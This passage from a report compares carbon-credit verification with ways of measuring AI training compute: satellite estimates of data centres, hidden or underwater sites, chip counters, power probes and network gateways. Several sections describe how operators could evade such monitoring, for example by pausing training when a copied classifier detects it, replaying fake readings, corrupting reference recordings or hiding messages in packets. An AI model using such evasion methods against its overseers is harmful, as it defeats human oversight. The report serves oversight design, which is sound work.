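West and colleagues, a university team, could measure forests in six countries after auditors had approved the claims, without the developers' permission, because Landsat images have been free since 2008 and Verra publishes project documents and many project boundaries. A rival team could use the same sources to examine the same places and challenge their methods. Buyers can also check projects this way. For the MIT white paper, the consortium, IBM and BBVA used satellite data and AI to re-estimate the carbon stored by two projects whose credits had been bought in 2023.

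The satellite images would have been of little use without the project documents, which told researchers where each project began and ended and how much deforestation its developer had predicted. Most of the 44 developers withheld the map of their reference area, so outsiders could not check that choice. Old images let researchers reconstruct a forest's history from before anyone thought of selling credits there. Outsiders can also photograph a data centre from orbit, but there is no similar public archive of its past computations.

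### Cookstoves and the limits of satellites

Some carbon projects depend on behaviour inside people's homes. A developer gives families stoves that burn less wood and claims credits for the wood they save. A simplified version of the calculation is:

credits = stoves × share in use × tonnes of wood saved per stove × non-renewable share × CO2 per tonne of wood

The non-renewable share is the part of the wood that will not grow back. Suppose a developer distributes 10,000 stoves and reports that 90 percent are in use, that each saves 2 tonnes of wood a year, and that 80 percent of the wood is non-renewable. At 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, the project earns 25,200 credits a year. If the true figures were 50 percent, 1.2 tonnes and 40 percent, it should have earned 4,200. Each figure is overstated by a factor of two or less, but together the overstatements multiply the credits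 by six.

Satellites can help estimate the non-renewable share of wood fuel, but they can't show whether a family cooked on the new stove or an open fire. Developers mostly rely on surveys in which interviewers visit a sample of homes, and people may give the answers they think the interviewer wants, especially if the stove was a gift. Many families also keep using their old stove alongside the new one. A temperature sensor can record when a stove gets hot, but someone has to install it, prevent tampering and still work out how much wood the old stove burned.

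The 11 percent that Probst and colleagues found for cookstoves was the lowest share among the project types with a measurable benefit. I am Renew's *Korean Utilities Have 6.4 Million Tonnes of Risky Cookstove Credits* (2026) reports that a UN body has cut one project's credits by about 40 percent, and that a European watchdog thinks the true figure is far lower still. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that critics suspect systematic over-crediting in a UN-approved stove project in Myanmar, where conflict makes checks difficult and auditors have worked remotely. The UN is due to review the concerns in February 2027.

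C-Quest Capital, once a prominent developer of cookstove projects, is the clearest case of alleged fraud. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and the head of its carbon accounting team, Tridip Goswami. The office alleges in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* that the scheme obtained credits worth tens of millions of dollars and an investment of more than $100 million. According to the law-firm site whistleblower.law, C-Quest reported that use of the stoves was widespread when hardly anyone used them. C-Quest's former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors.

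Verra reviewed 22 of C-Quest's 26 stove projects and found that they had received 5,004,915 excess credits. C-Quest had to compensate for the excess, and Verra cancelled that number of credits at C-Quest's request. The company filed for bankruptcy on 27 February 2025, while Newcombe was still facing the charges, according to REDD-Monitor's *C-Quest files for bankruptcy*. News outlets do not appear to have reported a trial or verdict since. C-Quest disclosed the misconduct to the authorities after its own investigation, whereas the forest cases began with outsiders comparing satellite images. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company.

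## Estimating AI compute from outside the data centre

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs outdoor chillers or cooling towers to remove it. Satellites can photograph this equipment. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity without asking its owner, much as researchers have measured deforestation in carbon projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes such estimates, and the formulas behind them, for large AI data centres around the world.

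### Finding and identifying a site

Epoch's analysts usually learn about a site from news reports, company announcements, social media or commercial databases. These may name only a town or county, so the analysts search the area on Google Earth and in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme. Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, and their 10-metre pixels show cleared land and new roofs but not individual machines. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

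From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for a combination of equipment on and around it. Cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators are plainer boxes in a row along a wall. Most sites also have a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered with electrical gear but in China is often indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

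The amount of cooling also helps distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that one cabinet of Nvidia's recent AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet elsewhere, so an AI building needs far more cooling for its size. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to separate AI data centres from other kinds. Heavy cooling narrows the possibilities but doesn't rule out a bitcoin mine, which also packs power-hungry chips closely together.

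### From cooling fans to chips

Once the analysts have located a site, they buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, in which they can count the fans on each cooling unit. They also identify the type of unit and measure the fans or the floor space it occupies. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and this model estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The first formula converts that heat to electrical power:

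IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead is a little above 1 because the coolers must also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence for the site.

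The second formula converts power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same machine as the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those machines. When Epoch has no detailed figures for a server, it multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to cover both overheads. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one accounts for 1,218 watts of IT power.

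The analysts can't see which chips are inside. Sometimes the company has said so. Otherwise they infer the type from separate estimates of which chips each company has bought, and assume that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. A final formula puts different chips on a common scale:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

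The divisor is the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading training runs now use. The peak is about half that with 16-bit numbers, the earlier standard.

Misidentifying a data centre's chips can distort an estimate of its compute more than an error in measuring its cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its first group of Nvidia B200 chips had 278,000 H100-equivalents and used 239 MW, or 1,163 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site whose Huawei Ascend chips provide 81,000 H100-equivalents and use 170 MW, or 476 per megawatt. An analyst who mistook one type of chip for the other would misestimate the compute by a factor of 2.4, even with a perfect estimate of the power.

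### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch's cooling estimate comes closest to the documented capacity at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The building in the image has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model's estimate of their combined capacity was 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat for every 3 gallons a minute. This confirms the cooling capacity, but the IT power is still uncertain. If the whole facility uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers, the IT power could be from about 175 to 210 MW.

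For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, including direct reports of the power supply and its own cooling and chip models. The resulting estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW. Permits are useful for comparisons like this because backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies have to tell local authorities how many they will install and how powerful they are. But plans change, and some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they need for normal operation.

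Epoch estimates that the IT power figures in its database are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. However, the analysts had adjusted the model to fit these same figures, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

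The worst error Epoch describes came from misidentifying the equipment. Its analysts applied the model for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, but the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The analysts noticed the mistake because the result, 1.5 gigawatts, was unrealistic for a building that size. A similar mistake that produced a plausible number would be harder to catch. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

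Using a company's own figures can make an estimate more accurate but less useful for checking the company. Estimates of Colossus 2's IT power in June 2026 were about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the gas turbines. Epoch published 946 MW, which it derived from a securities filing by SpaceX, the site's owner. That figure is probably the best estimate of the site's power, but a test of SpaceX's filing would need to use the 850 or 900 MW estimate, because the 946 MW figure assumes the filing is accurate.

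The Federation of American Scientists reports that in late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted whether satellite images could reveal a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Epoch's later results suggest they were too pessimistic about power capacity, though its analysts still need other evidence to identify the chips.

### Whether the site is running

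A finished building may have empty racks, so analysts look for signs of activity. At Horinger, they noticed coloured smears on some cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. In March 2026 they also saw water vapour above the towers of one building, but none above a neighbouring building that still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch counted it as operational.

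Thermal cameras detect a data centre's heat directly. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which coolers and transformers were warm and which parts of the site were dormant. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking temperatures over a day, because a data centre whose chips run constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range.

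Heat doesn't show what the computers are doing, though. The Rockdale site, for example, is a bitcoin mine. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, published by the market-intelligence company SynMax, describes a thermal drone flight over Stargate Abilene that found the heat exchangers of two buildings uniformly hot. SynMax called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on Nvidia's chips. The images are good evidence that equipment inside was drawing a lot of power, but the conclusion that the equipment was running AI comes from what Crusoe, the site's developer, had said about the building. SynMax itself expects the first heat from the next two buildings to come from tests before they open.

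### The largest run a site could host

Suppose the analysts have found a running site with 100 MW of IT power and know from another source that it contains H100s. Its capacity for training follows from the same formulas:

1. 100 million watts ÷ 1,218 watts per chip gives about 82,000 chips.
2. At the usual 40 percent of peak speed, they perform 82,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 6.5 × 10^19 operations a second.
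3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

This is 50 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and five times the threshold in the American state laws. The site could pass the EU threshold in under two days and the state threshold in 18 days.

Other reasonable assumptions change the total but not this conclusion. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve it. The same power would allow about 7 × 10^26 operations with the B200s at Colossus 2 and 3 × 10^26 with the Ascend chips at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, about an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, gives 139 MW for 100,000 H100s, which is more per chip than the 1.74 overhead implies. At that rate, the total would be 4.4 × 10^26. The strict maximum is higher than any of these, because 40 percent is only a typical rate. If H100s could run at full speed for the whole 90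 days, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

A developer that claimed to have trained a 5 × 10^27 FLOP model at this site in 90 days would therefore have to explain where the rest of the computing took place. Under-reporting is harder to detect. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model but declared 8 × 10^24, just under the EU's limit, the real run would have taken the site about three and a half days and the declared one about a day and a half. Satellite images could not show which figure was true, because the chips could have been doing other work for the rest of the quarter.

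The same site could have spent the 90 days in several ways:

| Use of the chips | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| One training run throughout | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Half the chips training one model, half serving customers | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Five training runs in a row | 1 × 10^26 FLOP each |
| Serving customers throughout | None |

The cooling units would look the same in all four cases, and a thermal image would look much the same if the chips were equally busy. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. Epoch's estimate for a Horinger building that will use the same chip implies that 160,000 of them would equal nearly 80,000 H100s in computing power. An analyst who saw only the building would conclude that it could host a training run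 of almost 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, although DeepSeek currently plans no training there.

Images don't reveal who is using the chips either. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which a competitor owned and had built for itself. Epoch assumes that Anthropic began using it by 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major change since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Epoch knew about the new user from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI share the Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a Chinese site with 221 MW of IT power, lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" owning and using the chips.

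This uncertainty affects many sites because companies rent so much computing power remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the developers of the most advanced models. Someone who assumed every large AI data centre was training such a model would greatly overestimate how much training takes place.

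### Overstating and understating

Carbon-project developers gain by overstating their results, but AI developers have mixed incentives. They have reason to understate their computing power, or not report it, to stay below a regulator's threshold. But they may exaggerate it to investors and customers, who like to see rapid growth.

Satellite images have exposed some of the exaggeration. Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 was running at a gigawatt, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists compared press releases about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still incomplete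 in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original opening date, in the third quarter of 2025, was also unrealistic, and it later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

Aerial photographs have also revealed equipment that a company was not supposed to have. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but by April 2025, photographs from an aircraft hired by campaigners showed 35. The Federation calls this a clear violation of the permit. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

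The photographs worked as a check because the turbines stood outdoors and could be counted against the number in the permit. A regulator could check a declared number of cooling units or megawatts in the same way. But a developer could exceed the compute it declared for a training run by using the same chips for a few more days, which photographs would not show.

### Undeclared sites

Unlike a carbon registry, a verifier of AI compute also has to show that no training run is missing, because the most important run could be one that nobody reported. Under a law like the EU's, a developer could use a known data centre and either leave the run undeclared or misreport it. Hidden data centres are a more serious concern for international agreements, because a government that signed a limit on training might secretly break it.

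Epoch AI's database of data centres gives some idea of how much of the world's AI compute outsiders can locate. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent. On 3 December 2026 the share was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

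The interval is wide mainly because nobody has an exact count of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates the total from chip sales, then compares it with its own uncertain estimates for each site. The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and many data centres below 100 MW attract little press coverage. But to rule out an undeclared cluster, a verifier would also have to account for this remainder, which isn't yet possible with the database.

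*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before it becomes too hard to find. The table combines the paper's descriptions of cooling equipment with the power and training figures from the 100 MW example. Its descriptions begin at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but larger sites have more of the same equipment.

| H100s | IT power | Largest run in 90 days | What an image would show |
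|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 122 MW | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower on a building that small would stand out. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW when nobody is trying to hide them.

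That figure rests on one small study, as its source acknowledges. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The result shows that a program can recognise large data centres in pictures of them, but finding an unknown one also requires somebody to photograph the right place and rule out false alarms. In a hypothetical country with 100 data centres among 100,000 large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other buildings would leave inspectors with about 1,000 false alarms to investigate alongside the 100 real sites.

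The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images a poor way to find unknown data centres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering the contiguous United States once would cost over $100 million, and the cheapest images might not be sharp enough to count cooling fans. Only a government could search on this scale, and many governments have their own satellites.

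The 10 MW limit fits the American thresholds better than the European one. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 16,000 H100s and 20 MW, which satellites should be able to detect. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take only about 1,600 H100s and 2 MW, well below the limit. A developer with 10 MW could still reach 10^26 FLOP by training for about six months. More efficient chips will also allow more training per megawatt, so a power level that is safe to ignore today may not be safe to ignore later.

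Electricity records could help identify smaller sites, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could prevent.

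#### Deliberate concealment

Estimating compute from outside is harder if someone disguises the building or puts it underground. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data centres large enough to train the most advanced models use too much power and land to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

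They also estimate an upper limit from chip production. Using Epoch's data, they could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If these were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, several times more than the largest known training runs. Nobody has evidence that such a site exists, but the limit is too high to be reassuring. A better record of chip sales would lower it without anyone searching more land.

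*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would draw about 150 MW, which existing undersea cables could easily supply, and cold seawater would cool it. Thermal satellites would probably not detect it except in calm, shallow water. Maintenance would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often have to reconnect cables or clean optical parts by hand.

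Construction would also be easy to spot. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables such a site would need, and trackers can follow these ships. They conclude that a government would be more likely to hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Satellites are again most useful before the site opens, when trucks, cables and excavated earth are visible.

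*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite and infrared images as a way to choose places to inspect. An inspector can enter a suspicious warehouse and see whether it contains AI chips. The paper also suggests seeking information from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment, and comparing the plans of known data centres with the finished buildings to check for hidden rooms. An outside image can't reveal such a room, and the extra cooling for it might look like spare capacity.

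### Training across several sites

Satellite monitoring depends on developers concentrating their chips. They normally do so because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which is fastest over short connections inside one building. Concentration also makes repairs easier.

Researchers have been developing methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data. A company can then combine several large data centres when no single location has enough electricity. The capacity of one site then no longer limits the size of a training run, and an outside estimate has to add up all the sites that might have taken part, because the images don't show which ones did.

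Rahman examined whether a developer could also use these methods to avoid regulation, by spreading a run across many sites that are each too small to report or notice. This wastes some computing power because the separate groups diverge between exchanges, and the losses generally grow with the number of sites. The losses are large for the biggest models, but Rahman found that they would not prevent runs above the current legal thresholds. These results come from a simulation based on published experiments, some of them at smaller scales, so the exact losses are uncertain. If the simulation is roughly right, a regulator that has found every large building could still have missed large training runs.

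Finding one of the smaller sites might not be enough either, because an inspector would still have to prove that its chips had contributed to a larger run. Rahman recommends requiring owners to register clusters that exceed limits on memory as well as speed, tracking chips after their sale, examining companies' accounts and encouraging employees to report violations.

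## Measuring training compute inside the data centre

Satellites can show the most training a site could host, but how much went into one model depends on what the chips were doing. Forest crews estimate carbon by putting trunk measurements into an allometric equation. AI developers can similarly estimate training compute with two equations, one based on the model and one on the chips that trained it.

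### Two ways to count

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips make a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four more. Engineers also call the weights parameters, so the first equation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

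Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the extra work of processing long documents, gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 percent more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the equation should include only the parameters active for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of 20.

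The second equation needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For language models it is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An analyst who wrongly assumed 8-bit numbers would calculate twice as many operations for the same 67 days.

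### What belongs in the total

Two honest developers could do the same work and report different totals unless they agree on what to count. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute but leaves many details unsettled. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

| Activity | Counted? | Reason |
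|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's own attempts at tasks | Yes | The attempts depend on what the model can do at the time |
| Answers from a "teacher" model during training | Yes, but not the teacher's own training | The answers are part of this model's training |
| Text that another model generated earlier (synthetic data) | No | Developers can reuse it for other models |
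| Experiments and abandoned runs | No | They don't change the released model's weights |
| Merging several models into one | Any shared base once, plus each model's separate training | Counting the base again would inflate the total |

The first row can make a large difference. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would understate the compute by a factor of more than 500.

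Excluding synthetic data generation from the compute count leaves a loophole, because a developer could use a lot of compute to generate excellent training text with one model and report only the modest run that trained the next. It also conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before release. But this compute would be difficult to count, because a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only the best, and nobody can tell from the text it kept how much computation went into the rest.

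Recomputation causes a different kind of disagreement. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The developer may have honestly left out the repeated work because it does not contribute to the model's learning, but an instrument on the chips would record it.

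Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that this hardly matters when thresholds differ by factors of ten. It could matter near a threshold, because a developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave out nearly a fifth and report less than 10^25. These outside experts' proposals do not bind the Commission, which published its own guidelines in 2025.

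### Comparing the two figures

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures. For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4, and earlier research found that they usually agree to within a factor of two. The regulator would compare the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) with the threshold. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 from the model and 1.4 × 10^25 from the chips, the mean would be 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU's limit.

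In their view, a difference of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then demand the figures behind each estimate, or make a third estimate from the energy used. It could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though strong performance might reflect a better training method.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two estimates can't detect a developer that falsifies both the token count and the training time. If Meta had wanted to hide the size of its run, it could have declared 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion and 17 days instead of 67. Both methods would then have given almost the same result, about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the threshold.

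The two figures may not be independent even if the developer reports both honestly. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they put that utilisation into the second equation, the chips, time and peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. A regulator therefore needs evidence of chip activity that does not come from the developer's token count.

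### Cloud providers' records

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already has some of this evidence in its records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these records as the most immediately available form of monitoring. Providers know which chips a customer used and for how many hours, how the network connected them, and how much power and bandwidth the chips used. A regulator could use this information to calculate the most training the customer could have done. If the customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months, a large training run would be a likely explanation.

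Providers already keep these records for billing and maintenance, so no new technology is needed. Legal access is harder. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand the data, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers to confirm what the developers report. Their confirmation would be much less convincing where the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

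A developer could also divide a run among several providers so that each sees only a small job. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect this. But Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the argument depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, even when the customer has disguised it.

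### The chips' own counters

Nvidia's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether nine of these counters, read once a second, could distinguish training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including ordinary training, chatbots answering questions, scientific software and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time when nobody was trying to disguise the work, and it wrongly flagged other work as training about 3 percent of the time. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips serving customers would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any moment, so a regulator would have to look for patterns across many chips or accept a less sensitive classifier.

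Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. They tested each type of disguise on a classifier trained on every type except that one. It detected at least 99.6 percent of the training that was spread over several chips. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, but the largest machines in the tests had only eight.

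The most successful disguises relied on knowledge of how the classifier worked. One placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each. Another ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy started to detect it. Against disguises of this type that were new to the classifier, the detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

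These results hold only if the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reads the counters, and could make it replay old readings from running a chatbot while the chips train a model. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, signatures on the readings and a guarantee that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. A cloud provider monitoring a customer has more reason to trust the readings, because the customer usually can't alter the provider's system.

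Knowing that a chip is training also doesn't reveal how many operations it performs. *FLOP around and find out*, an experiment on two older Nvidia V100 chips, estimated this from the same kind of readings. In its simplest form, the calculation is

operations = (energy above idle − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

The experimenter ran training jobs of known size to find the overhead and the energy per operation, then estimated the size of other jobs. The typical error was 12.9 percent using power alone and 10.4 percent with a small neural network. Deliberate changes to the training raised the typical error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case they hid 41 percent of the operations, enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations to pass as one below 10^25. Six-second pauses also made the monitoring program count one run as four jobs. The same person designed both the estimator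 and the attacks, so a determined company might evade measurement more effectively.

### Power meters and probes

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching its own instruments to the power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. From a five-second recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. Training was recognisable mainly because the current dips briefly when the chip updates the weights.

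Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but detected the fourth, which mixed LoRA fine-tuning with ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The main drawback is that somebody has to install and guard a probe on every chip the verifier wants to monitor, and the experiment covered only one chip.

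In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier instead records what permitted work looks like on the operator's chip, then investigates anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. In tests with a small model on one H200, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between inference jobs, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

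However, a dishonest operator can corrupt the reference recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The system then missed all of the training in one of the three test runs where training ran alongside inference, and it raised no alarms on permitted work to suggest a problem. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with some would not have exposed the corruption. A forest developer that chooses its own reference area has a similar opportunity, but in a data centre the verifier can supervise the recording.

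A single meter on the cable into a data centre would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

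Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise training, and only one worked well. By making some training steps much larger than others, an operator could hide up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but at least 87 percent of such runs could still be detected from a full day of readings. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and their main results assume that power supplies and any energy storage do not smooth out the rhythm. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms.

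### Network taps

To use a model it had trained in secret, a developer would have to send the model's weights or answers out of the data centre, and a device on the outgoing cables could record them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving. The verifier receives the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared computation and compares the results.

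The chance of catching a false record through random checks is calculated the same way as for replaying training steps. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The gateway also rewrites unused parts of each data packet and changes the packet's timing, because a developer could hide messages in either.

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device but expected that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not observe training directly, and it would be useless if someone carried the weights out on a disk or installed a hidden radio link. Guards and inspections would have to rule out both. Taps on the cables between machines, like those that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for checking training logs, would give more direct evidence of training but would have to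 handle far more data.

### Signed measurements from chips

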